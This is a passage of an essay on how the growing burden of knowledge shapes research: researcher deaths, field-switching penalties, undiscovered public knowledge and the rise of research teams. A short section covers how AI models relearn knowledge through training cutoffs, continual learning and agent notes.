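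None of these explanations predicts that physicists alone would become younger in the 1920s. Life expectancy was rising for everyone, and employers and funders had no obvious reason to relax their demands in one science just as its old theories were failing. The episode is the best evidence that people need less training when there is less to learn, but it is only one episode, and Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified its cause.

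### What colleagues lose

When a researcher dies, colleagues keep the papers but lose whatever the researcher knew but never wrote down, and somebody has to learn it again. Economists have measured this loss by following the colleagues of researchers who died young.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records for all US patent inventors from 1996 to 2012. Eight years after an inventor's early death, the co-inventors were earning 4% less and producing 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The loss occurred in close-knit teams, mainly because the death ended a collaboration that experience had made more valuable over time. A replacement who knew the same science would still lack that experience, so better education or wider reading could not prevent the whole loss.

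*Knowledge Transmission Within and Across Age Groups of Inventors* (Esposito, 2024) found that losing a younger collaborator reduced people's output more than losing an older one, even though older colleagues have had more years to learn. The study used 13,305 inventors who died before the age of 60. People who lost a collaborator aged 20 to 44 afterwards produced 8.6% fewer patents a year than people who lost one aged 45 to 59. The gap was widest ten to twelve years after the death, long after any shared project would have ended.

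Esposito attributes the gap to the newer knowledge that younger inventors bring. The gap was larger in fast-moving fields, and people who had lost a young collaborator later cited older patents than they otherwise would have. Differences in how much the dead inventors had produced, or how closely they had worked with the survivors, did not explain the gap. The study relies on death dates compiled by Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman in *The Age of Invention*, who are less confident in those dates than in the inventors' ages. However, random errors in the dates would tend to hide an effect like this one rather than create it.

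Jones's model leaves out this difference between old and new knowledge because its innovators never fall behind. If Esposito is right, losing knowledge that has only just reached the frontier does the most harm, perhaps because few other people have learned it yet. An older inventor may know more, but more of that knowledge has either spread to colleagues or gone out of date.

### What a star's death makes room for

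The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If so, a scientist's death could help a field even as it hurts the scientist's colleagues. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61.

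For each star, they found the small subfields in which that person had recently published, using an algorithm that groups papers by subject matter rather than by who wrote or cited them. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars had not died, and counted the papers in each before and after the death, leaving out the star's own.

After a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the rise added more papers than the fall removed. The total rose by about 5%, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change.

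The newcomers came mostly from other fields. They drew on different earlier work than the people already there did, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since most of them entered after the death of an especially accomplished star. Fewer entered where the star's collaborators formed a tight network or held positions from which they could limit access to money and publication.

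These results come from the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly separate subfields. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them to pure mathematics, with its very small teams, or to particle physics, with its enormous ones. The results are also more about a dominant person leaving a field than about death itself. A star who retired or changed fields might make room in the same way, and colleagues could still ask them how the equipment works.

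So science also gains something when one generation replaces another. If researchers lived and worked for 300 years, science would lose less expertise, but it would need another way to let outsiders into established fields. AI could raise a similar problem. If most of the researchers in a field were copies of one model, they might share the same preferences about which ideas are worth pursuing, with no staggered retirements to make room for other views.

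### What AI models still have to relearn

Copies of a trained AI model start with everything it learned, so copying removes the main reason Jones gives for long training. A company can also store a retired model and run it again years later with its knowledge intact. Some learning still has to be repeated, but less often than once per researcher.

Part of the work of learning recurs with each new generation of AI models. Developers usually train a new base model from the beginning, because a change in its size or design means that the old model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, no longer fit. They can save effort by reusing cleaned data or by training the new model on the old one's answers. The new model still has to learn subjects such as chemistry, but only once for all its copies.

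A model's knowledge from training also stops at a certain date, its training cutoff. In October 2026, 42,000 new papers appeared on arXiv. At that rate, if a model is released six months after its cutoff, its training data lack about 250,000 newer papers. The model can search for them, but it can process only as much text at once as fits in its context window. A window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, holds about a hundred papers of 7,600 words each.

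The model therefore has to find and reread the relevant new papers for each job. Because it reads far faster than a person, this takes much less time than a human researcher spends keeping up. The greater danger is that it won't look for them. A model that learned in training that a problem was unsolved may not search for a solution published last month.

What an AI model learns while working is harder to keep. An agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as search or code) might spend hours discovering that two columns in a data set are swapped. Working on a task usually does not change the model's weights, so when the job ends, the discovery survives only if the agent or its user has saved it somewhere. Otherwise the next copy starts without it, much as a new employee would if the last one had left no notes.

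Continual learning, in which a model goes on updating its weights as it works, would address this directly. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning can overwrite old. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As the network learned to add two, it lost the ability to add one. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces the forgetting, but the model must then repeat some of its old training every time it learns something new.

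Language models can also forget old material as they learn new material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model turn a passage into training material and update its own weights with it. Afterwards the model could answer more questions about the passage without seeing it. But as it took in more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

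In 2026 the common approach is still to save an AI agent's lessons as text without changing its weights. Agents keep notes and instruction files and search records of earlier jobs, while developers put broader improvements into the next round of training. Unlike a human memory, a note can be used by a thousand copies of the agent as soon as one of them has written it. But notes contain only what the agent wrote down, and each copy must find the right one and make room for it in its context window. A skill that comes from long practice may be impossible to write down, which is also why a dead colleague's papers are a poor substitute for the colleague.

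If continual learning became reliable, it would bring back part of the human problem. A thousand copies of a model that updated their weights on different jobs would no longer be identical. Developers can sometimes merge the weights of copies that have changed only a little, but the changes can interfere with one another. Where merging failed, each copy would have knowledge that the others lacked, and they would have to teach one another.

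## Why researchers specialize and what it costs them to change fields

Jones's model predicts that expertise narrows if knowledge deepens quickly enough. Because nobody records how much an inventor knows, Jones used patents to measure how often inventors switch fields from one patent to the next. Inventors who have reached the frontier of only one field should find it hard to invent in another.

### How often inventors switch fields

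The US patent office sorts patents into 414 main classes. Jones counted a switch whenever two consecutive applications by the same inventor fell into different classes. The count includes only patents with a single inventor, because a solo inventor has to supply all the expertise. A chemist who joins a team of electronics engineers gets an electronics patent without having learned any electronics, so if team patents were included, inventors who became narrower and joined more teams could seem to switch as often as ever.

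Jones also had to correct for the end of the data in 1999. Someone who applied for a patent in 1976 had over twenty years to apply for another, while someone who applied in 1997 had two. Inventors are more likely to switch fields after a long gap, so the shorter time left to later inventors would make switching seem to decline even if habits hadn't changed. Jones therefore kept only pairs of applications made within three years of each other, and only patents granted within three years of application. This left 215,855 pairs from 1975 to 1993, all from relatively fast inventors. Switching fell by 9.4% a decade without the correction and by 6.4% with it.

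On average, solo inventors switched patent class 53.5% of the time. That share fell by about three percentage points a decade, or 6% of its average, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialization per decade. The percentage decline was similar when Jones used 36 broader fields or six. Switching became rarer in 34 of the 36 fields, and the decline was statistically significant in 20.

Solo inventors who changed field also took about a month longer to file their next patent application than those who stayed, perhaps because they had to learn the new field first. A month is very little time to learn a field, but the figure excludes anyone who took more than three years to file again.

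Inventors switched fields less often when their last patent built on more earlier patents, as the model predicts for deeper fields. Jones gives this result less weight because a recent burst of patents may only mean that a field is productive, which gives people good reason to stay.

The whole measure has a similar weakness, since it shows what inventors do and not what they know. If cheaper communication made teams easier to form, teams would take on more of the ideas that span two fields, and solo inventors' patents would become narrower even if no one knew less. What happens to people who leave their fields is better evidence of whether missing knowledge keeps others from leaving.

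### How far people move and how their work fares

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, followed people who moved, using millions of papers and patents. Jones is one of the authors. They measured the size of each move, or pivot, by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those that the same person's papers cited over the previous three years:

pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

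Here u lists how many times the new paper cites each journal, and v does the same for the earlier papers. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Pivot size is 0 if the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common. If the earlier papers cited journals A and B equally and the new one cites B and C equally, the pivot size is 0.5. A paper with several authors gets the average of their pivot sizes. For patents, the measure uses technology classes instead of journals.

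Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had modelled crime patterns wrote about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95. Another, who had worked on immunity to HIV and influenza, wrote about a COVID-19 vaccine candidate (0.51). A third researcher, who had already studied another coronavirus in camels, wrote about isolating the new one (0.18).

Hill and colleagues then looked at how often the work became a hit, meaning it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

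| | Number | Hit rate, smallest pivots | Hit rate, largest pivots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1970–2015 | 25.8 million | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| US patents, 1980–2015 | 1.72 million | 8.0% | 3.8% |

The further a researcher's work moves from their earlier work, the less impact it has, a decline called the pivot penalty. It affects ordinary papers as well as hits. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer.

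The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 scientific fields with enough papers to test. The other fields contain only 0.18% of papers, and the measure may not suit some of these fields. For example, scholars of the visual arts publish largely in books. In computer science, the database treats each year's conference as a new journal, so researchers can seem to have moved when they haven't.

The penalty has also grown over the past five decades in 88% of scientific fields and 76% of patent classes. A rising burden of knowledge would have this effect, because newcomers have more to learn as a field's knowledge accumulates.

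### Do people who move write weaker papers anyway?

If less successful researchers change direction more often, papers that follow large pivots will tend to have low impact even if changing direction does no harm. Hill and colleagues checked for this by comparing papers by the same person, using researchers who had published more than once in the same journal between 2005 and 2010.

| Papers compared | Fall in hit rate from pivot size 0 to 1 |
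|---|---|
| All papers | 7.5 percentage points |
| Papers by the same person | 4.1 |
| Papers by the same person in journals of the same field | 4.3 |
| Papers by the same person in the same journal | 3.1 |

Differences between people therefore account for nearly half of the penalty. Changing fields may not cause all of the rest, because researchers choose when to move. Someone might change fields after running out of good ideas, and their next paper might have been weak in any field.

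Hill and colleagues used retractions to study what happens when researchers are pushed out of their line of research. They identified 13,455 retracted papers and followed researchers who had cited one before its retraction but had not written it. After the retraction, those who had cited the paper more than once moved further from their earlier work than similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Their average pivot size rose by 0.037, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

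The fall is suspiciously large for such a small move. If the move caused all of it, moving the full distance from 0 to 1 would carry a penalty of 19 percentage points, more than four times the figure for papers by the same person. People who have to leave may well do worse than people who choose to. But a retraction can also damage the work of people who stay in the area, which would make moving look more harmful than it is.

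A smaller test in psychology has the same problem. In 2015 a large project reported that 64 of 100 psychology findings published in 2008 had failed to replicate. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies moved only 0.014 more than others, and their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the move caused the whole drop, a move of 1 would lower the hit rate by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but the loss of confidence in their subject probably hurt these researchers directly.

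COVID-19 drew researchers to a new subject without forcing them out of their old one. They published about 95,500 papers on it in 2020. These were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each by how often its journal had published highly cited papers. The penalty for changing subjects persisted, even though COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than usual for their fields and more of those authors were working together for the first time. It appeared in both large and small teams, with or without new co-authors.

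However, the penalty was less consistent than usual for COVID-19 papers. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in about 60% of fields, compared with 90% for other papers from 2020. In some fields, strong demand for the research may have made up for inexperience. Other fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so chance could have hidden a penalty.

### Missing knowledge or lost reputation?

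A researcher who changes fields leaves behind a reputation as well as knowledge. Readers in the new field may overlook a good paper because they have never heard of its author. If the penalty for changing fields came entirely from this loss of reputation, it would be weak evidence about the limits of learning.

Papers in the same journal reach roughly the same readers, and comparing only within journals makes the penalty 26% less steep, 3.1 percentage points instead of 4.1. That 26% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of reputation, because editors may send a pivoting author's work to a lesser journal when the work is worse, in which case the difference between journals also reflects missing knowledge. Reputation can also vary within a journal, since a general one such as *Nature* has readers in many fields, and only some of them may know the author.

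Researchers at the start of their careers have little reputation to lose, but the penalty appears among them too. Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, looking only at researchers who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. The penalty was 5.0 percentage points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 in years four to nine and 3.1 after that. The differences between these groups are within the margin of error. However, a beginner with five papers probably has senior co-authors, whose names may matter more to readers than the beginner's.

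PhD applicants provide a cleaner test, since most have no research reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to a large US public university from 2013 to 2023, of which 38.5% were for a different subject from the applicant's previous degree. The university admitted 15% of applicants. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, an average-sized change of subject reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, about as much as having a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

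Admission still depends on trust as well as knowledge. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. This effect was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, but it was on both alternative measures. If the effect is real, a contact in the new field helps a good deal, either because professors trust the recommender or because the letter shows that the applicant has already learned some of the subject.

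Students' progress after admission is clearer evidence of missing knowledge. At any given time, those who had changed subject by an average distance were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than those who had not changed, as would be expected if they had to learn what their classmates already knew. They published about as much and were cited about as often. Perhaps a few years of training is enough to make up the gap, although admissions committees had already selected the applicants they thought most likely to cope.

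Hill and colleagues also examined the 1.07 million preprints that researchers posted between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, but only two thirds of those with the largest pivots did. If that held for all research, the 2.2% hit rate for the farthest papers would fall to about 1.5% once unpublished papers were counted. Weaker work or wary referees could explain the gap in publication.

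Patents can be valued without relying on academic reputation. Hill and colleagues used estimates of the market value of 802,000 patents belonging to listed companies, based on how the company's share price moved on the day the patent office issued each patent. Patents far from their inventors' earlier work were worth substantially less. Investors have little reason to care whether other engineers have heard of the inventor, so this suggests the inventions themselves were less valuable. But the company may also have been new to the field and lacked the factories or customers to profit from a good invention.

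### What a single paper's impact leaves out

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes reviews of research, commissioned an evaluation of the study before it appeared in *Nature*. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the one evaluator praised the study's data and broad scope but raised concerns about its use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and too little attention to the benefits of pivoting.

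The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of some 40,000 journals, although only 5% of papers then had a pivot size above 0.5. This is good evidence that the penalty applies to changing fields and not only journals. The penalty is also similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, so the papers do not seem to be merely slow to gain citations, though this only partly settles the question of timing. Changing journal preferences could explain some of the penalty's steepening in science, but not its steepening in patents.

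The concern that the study misses the benefits of changing fields is harder to answer. A biologist who moves into chemistry makes one or two large pivots. After three years, the biologist's new chemistry papers count as small pivots, so their success counts as evidence for staying in one field. The study is therefore a good measure of how much researchers lose when they move, but it cannot show whether moving was a mistake over a whole career.

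A field may also gain from newcomers who do not themselves benefit from moving. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died wrote unusually many highly cited papers. Those outsiders may have been exceptions who came with a promising idea, while the average for all pivots also includes researchers who moved because a grant ran out. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots tended to cite combinations of journals that were unusual for science as a whole, not only for their authors. So people who change fields do bring together ideas that others rarely combine, even if most of the resulting papers have little impact.

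### Two halves of one finding

When researchers stay in their fields, they can miss a discovery even though all the evidence for it has been published. The information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". It goes undiscovered because the parts of the evidence are in separate literatures whose authors do not read one another. Swanson described such literatures as "complementary but disjoint", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

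Swanson's best-known example, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels, usually in the fingers and toes, narrow too much in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such connections, describes the search:

1. Swanson looked through articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff.
2. This suggested searching for research on those properties of blood, leaving out any article with Raynaud's in its title.
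3. That research included findings that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes another link between the two literatures. Patients' platelets tended to clump together, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces clumping. Swanson was not a physician and had done no experiments. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a small double-blind trial in which fish oil delayed the onset of symptoms in the cold in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but not in those whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease.

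Swanson later found a similar link between magnesium and migraine. Specialists could have been excellent at their own subjects and still missed both links. A Raynaud's specialist could have called an expert on fish oil, but had no reason to. The idea required knowledge from both fields, so easier teamwork would not have helped until somebody had thought of it.

A researcher who has read both literatures must still choose which links between them to pursue. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested a program that listed everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's and ranked it by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, and magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. Swanson didn't work down such a list, and counting connections is a crude way to rank candidates, but someone who knew both literatures would still have had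 a great many possible links to choose from, most of them presumably worthless. We can learn little from well-known successes such as fish oil about how many plausible links fail.

### How much of specialization comes from limited learning?

No study has measured how much of specialization is due to limited learning and how much is due to rewards. Missing knowledge seems to explain more of the penalty for changing fields. The penalty remains when comparing papers by the same researcher in the same journal, doctoral students who change subject graduate more slowly, and investors value inventions less when they are far from the inventor's experience. A researcher with broad recall would avoid much of this penalty because they would already know the new field's published work, but they would still lack its tacit knowledge. They might also lack practice, and Adam Smith thought the benefits of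 practice were reason enough to specialize.

Rewards have more influence on whether researchers try to change fields. Hill and colleagues found that the share of papers with grant support falls steadily as pivot size rises, since funders usually pay for a particular programme. Companies also tell many of their inventors what to work on. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that universities should take the pivot penalty into account when they hire and promote. That would make moving safer for researchers, but would not by itself make up for missing knowledge. More people might then move and write papers with little impact, which could still be worthwhile if a few found something like the link between fish oil and Raynaud's.

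Reputation is harder to separate from limited learning, because it partly comes from limits on readers. Someone with time for 250 papers a year has to choose among many thousands, and a familiar name makes the choice quicker. As the literature grows, readers may rely on names more, which could be another reason the penalty has steepened. Readers who could take in everything would need this shortcut less, but they would still want to know who did the work, because a paper can't fully show how carefully its author ran the experiment.

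## Why research moved from individuals to teams

Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor needed Federico Faggin to turn their design for Intel's first microprocessor into a working chip. Faggin had spent the previous years developing a new way of making transistors, and a history of the project that Jones quotes suggests he was probably the only person in the world who knew how to do it. Intel named all three on the patent, but not Masatoshi Shima, an engineer at the Japanese calculator company that had ordered the chip, who helped Faggin with the design.

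In Jones's model, narrower experts need more teammates to work on the same idea, so teams should have grown as expertise narrowed. Teams have grown, but people also work together for reasons other than filling gaps in their knowledge.

### How much teams have grown

The average US patent had 1.70 inventors in 1975 and 2.25 by 1999, a rise of 32%. Jones found that teams grew in all 36 technological fields and in all seven categories of patent owner.

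Drug patents had the largest teams, with 2.90 inventors on average, and patents for amusement devices had the smallest, with 1.41. This fits the prediction that deeper fields have larger teams, but inventing a drug also takes more laboratory work than inventing a toy. Jones's better test again uses the number of earlier patents behind each patent. Among patents with a very large number behind them, an increase of one standard deviation in that number went with about one more inventor. The relationship also appeared within fields. Larger teams cited fewer patents directly, so longer citation lists do not explain it.

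Academic research shows the same trend. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) found in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* that teams grew in the second half of the twentieth century in 170 of 171 science and engineering fields, all 54 social science fields, and 24 of 27 arts and humanities fields. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000.

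Using 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, Wuchty and colleagues also found that teams' work received more citations than individuals' work, and that this advantage had grown. The advantage remained after they accounted for self-citation. Teams had also come to produce the most highly cited work in areas where solo authors once led. This does not mean that people achieve more in teams than they would separately, because a paper by four people uses four people's time. Four people can also present it at conferences, which may bring in citations regardless of its quality.

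### Five purposes of a team

The number of authors on a paper does not show why they worked together. A team can serve at least five purposes, and only one of them, pooling knowledge, works around the limit on how much one person can learn.

| Purpose | Example | Would someone who had learned everything published still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling knowledge | A chip designer joins two computer architects | Only for tacit knowledge |
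| Adding hands | Technicians feed and weigh thousands of mice | Yes |
| Working in parallel | Astronomers time the 1769 transit of Venus from Tahiti and Norway | Yes |
| Checking one another | A second mathematician reads a proof | Yes |
| Sharing equipment or credit | Physicists share a particle accelerator | Yes |

Extra hands and parallel work make up for human limits other than those on learning, since a person has to sleep and can be in only one place. Having a colleague check the work helps even people who know their subject thoroughly. In Abraham Luchins's water-jug experiment of 1942, which Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili describe in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, participants worked through five problems that could all be solved by the same laborious method. They then got problems that also had a much simpler solution. None of them found it, but over 60% of a comparison group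 did after Luchins had warned them to be careful. The participants who missed it knew enough to find it but had fallen into a habit, and a colleague without that habit might have noticed the simpler solution.

The microprocessor is an imperfect example of pooling knowledge, because Faggin contributed tacit knowledge from his own work. If only one person in the world knew how to do the next step, Hoff could not have learned it from a library, however fast he read. Even a researcher with broad recall would have needed Faggin.

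Most teams serve several of these purposes at once. To find out how much pooling knowledge matters, economists have looked for events that suddenly changed how much researchers had to know.

### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

Until about 1990 the Soviet government seldom let its mathematicians travel, publish abroad or read foreign journals, and few outsiders could read Russian. When the restrictions ended, decades of results became available in the West within a few years. In May 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

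Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, treated the Soviet collapse as a sudden advance of the knowledge frontier for mathematicians elsewhere. The advance was larger in subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been especially strong, such as partial differential equations, than in those where they had been much less so, such as commutative algebra. Agrawal and colleagues ranked 33 subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s and compared the top three with the bottom three, using 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010. They excluded every paper with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians would not inflate team sizes.

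| | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three subfields with the most Soviet work | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Three subfields with the least | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew by 33% in subfields with more Soviet work to learn and by 23% in the others, a relative difference of about 8% (1.33/1.23 = 1.08). A regression that allowed for differences between subfields and years gave the same figure. Agrawal and colleagues divide 8% by 33% to estimate that the new knowledge accounted for 24% of the growth in the Soviet-rich subfields. The burden of knowledge could account for more of the growth, because ordinary accumulation of knowledge may explain some of the growth common to both groups.

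Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also started citing Soviet journals more, and their research narrowed. The number of topics they had published on in the previous five years fell by 7% relative to the other group. It fell by 6% among authors five years into their careers, but by only about 1% when Agrawal and colleagues followed the same people over time. So most of the narrowing seems to have come from newcomers, as Jones's model implies, since its innovators choose their breadth at the start of their careers.

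This may also be why the effect on teams was slow. The gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990, took about eight years to become statistically significant, and was still widening in 2010. Someone who began a doctorate in 1990 would have been a few years into a career by 1998. But the delay also left more time for something else to widen the gap.

The 8% estimate is also fragile because it comes from only six subfields. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three with all the others, the extra growth fell to about 5%, which by the same arithmetic would explain 15% of the rise. When they used each subfield's rank instead of a top group, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

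Competition for jobs, like new knowledge, might have made teams larger. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Americans whose research overlapped with theirs became less productive and more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or stop publishing. A mathematician worried about tenure might join several shared projects to spread the risk. To test this explanation, Agrawal and colleagues looked at papers in Japanese journals, since there is no record of Soviet mathematicians migrating to Japan. Teams in the Soviet-rich subfields grew by about 7% more there too. This makes competition less likely to be the main cause, although foreigners publish in Japanese journals and mathematicians look for jobs worldwide.

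### Specialists and generalists after the collapse

If a field's frontier starts moving faster, people who divide their time among several fields should find it harder to keep up. Teodoridis and colleagues tested this on 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians who had each published at least four papers in the 1980s. They measured how widely each person had published as

diversification = 1 − √(Σ s²)

where s is the share of the person's papers in one subfield and the sum runs over all 33. Someone who has published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who has divided their papers evenly between two scores 0.29. The study defines specialists as people who scored 0 and generalists as the most diversified tenth, who scored above 0.29.

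After 1989, in subfields that Soviet work affected little, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to that of generalists, counting each paper once plus once for every citation. In the fast-changing subfields that Soviet work affected most, specialists' relative output rose by about 43%, a change 83% more favourable to specialists (0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43).

Specialists there also gained collaborators, by up to 46% relative to generalists, again measured against the slower subfields. The findings also held among authors in Japan, so competition from immigrants is unlikely to explain them.

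Jones's model would predict the gain for specialists, because as the knowledge needed in a field gets deeper, it becomes better to specialize more narrowly. But narrowness was a disadvantage in the slower subfields. Teodoridis and colleagues suggest that specialists in a stable field eventually use up the promising combinations of ideas within it, while generalists can borrow from elsewhere. A mathematician with enough time to stay at the frontier of several subfields would have both advantages.

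### When a cheap sensor replaced a specialist

The Soviet collapse gave mathematicians more to learn. If an event instead reduces what people need to know, teams that exist only to supply knowledge their members lack individually should shrink.

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for its Xbox games console, for about $150. Within days, hobbyists had published software that let an ordinary computer read the sensor. Researchers could now use a Kinect to track movement, which had previously required expensive equipment and often someone who knew how to build or run it.

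In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Florenta Teodoridis used the Kinect to study who joins research teams. Once the Kinect made motion sensing cheap, teams needed specialists in it less, and specialists from other areas began to join motion-sensing research by working with generalists. For example, a physiotherapist studying how stroke patients walk might once have needed an engineer to measure the movement. With a Kinect, the physiotherapist might instead need a colleague who knew enough about both computing and rehabilitation to see what the sensor could be used for.

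Researchers therefore needed motion-sensing specialists at least partly because they lacked the expertise themselves, and that need shrank when the Kinect supplied it. They still worked in teams, because cheap motion sensing made new combinations of fields worth trying, and those combinations required other partners. The Kinect is an imperfect test, though, because it lowered the price of equipment as well as the need for expertise, and either change could have brought in outsiders.

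### Instruments, communication and authorship

Expensive instruments explain the largest teams. In 2015, 5,154 authors from the two main experiments at CERN's particle collider published a joint estimate of the Higgs boson's mass. None of them could have made that measurement alone, however much they studied. Agrawal and colleagues point out that team size grew fastest in physics and astronomy in the 1980s and 1990s, while mathematics had the smallest teams of 12 fields in 1981 and some of the slowest growth afterward.

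But teams have also grown in fields where equipment is cheap, such as the social sciences and mathematics. Wuchty and colleagues found that the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) looked for other signs of a rising burden among 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at which researchers first published in one of these journals rose, and so did the number of co-authors. Single-author papers came to cite more references, a rough indication of how much one person had to draw on.

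The cost of instruments would not explain any of these three trends in mathematics, but a rising burden of knowledge would. Each trend could also have another cause. Leading journals may have become harder to get into, which would delay a first publication, and online search makes it easier to find things to cite.

Air travel, phone calls and email made it easier to work with someone in another city, which could have encouraged teamwork in every field. Electronic networks did increase collaboration in the 1980s, but social scientists were forming more teams long before they had email. If distance had been the main obstacle, collaboration between institutions should also have risen from the start. *Multi-university research teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) found that collaboration between universities had become more common in science generally. *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*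 (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2025) studied nearly 500,000 economics publications and working papers going back to 1886. The number of authors per paper rose over the whole period, but collaboration across institutions declined in the twentieth century and increased only in the twenty-first. For much of that time, something other than easier long-distance contact must have been bringing economists together.

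If researchers fix the breadth of their expertise at the start of their careers, as in Jones's model, teams should grow mainly because narrower generations replace broader ones. Cheaper communication or new incentives would instead lead researchers of all ages to collaborate more at the same time. *Age, Cohort and Co-Authorship* (2015) attributes perhaps 20% of the rise of co-authorship in economics to differences between generations and most of the rest to changes across the whole profession. This is the strongest evidence that the burden of knowledge is not the main cause of team growth, at least in economics. It is not decisive, because older economists also fall behind as the frontier moves and may look for partners who have kept up.

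The profession-wide change may partly reflect a shift in who gets credit. If a university counts a joint paper as one full paper for each author, two people who each write one paper a year can put both names on both and seem twice as productive. Laboratories have also begun to list as authors people they would once have thanked in the acknowledgements. Such changes can happen quickly, and the number of authors per paper in economics has recently risen quickly. The average economics paper had 1.2 authors in 1950, 2.0 in 2010 and 2.7 in 2018, according to figures from Jones that Marginal Revolution quotes in *The rise of research teams in economics* (2021). Economics is unlikely to have become that much harder to learn between 2010 and 2018.

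Courtesy authorship is less of an option on patents, because US law requires an application to name the true inventors and a court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong ones. Patent teams still grew by about a third. Changes in companies may have contributed, since Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang argue that a firm's boundaries restrict whom its inventors can work with. For example, an inventor whose employer takes over a rival gains new potential collaborators without becoming more specialized.

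### The cost of dividing the work

Teams gain from their members' combined knowledge, but they also lose time and make errors in coordinating their work. Jones's model leaves out these losses. A team of three contains three pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of ten contains 45. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because one group's software reported the effect of thruster firings in imperial units and another group's software treated the numbers as metric. Everyone involved knew how to convert units, and a single person doing both jobs would probably not have made the mistake.

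Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people specialize. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that coordination costs are often the tighter limit. A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Suppose that in a team of n people

output per person = h√n − c(n − 1)

where h is the amount of available knowledge and c is the cost to each person of coordinating with one more colleague. The gain, h√n, rises with n because each member of a larger team can specialize more. The best team size is (h/2c)². If h is 4 and c is 1, the best team has four members, who produce 5 each. Someone working alone would produce 4, and so would each member of a team of nine.

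Doubling h or halving c increases the best team size from 4 to 16, and doing both increases it to 64. Each change therefore increases the effect of the other, and team size alone is not enough to tell whether knowledge has grown or coordination has become easier. Easier coordination can also cause specialization, because people who can easily find a partner have less reason to learn a second field.

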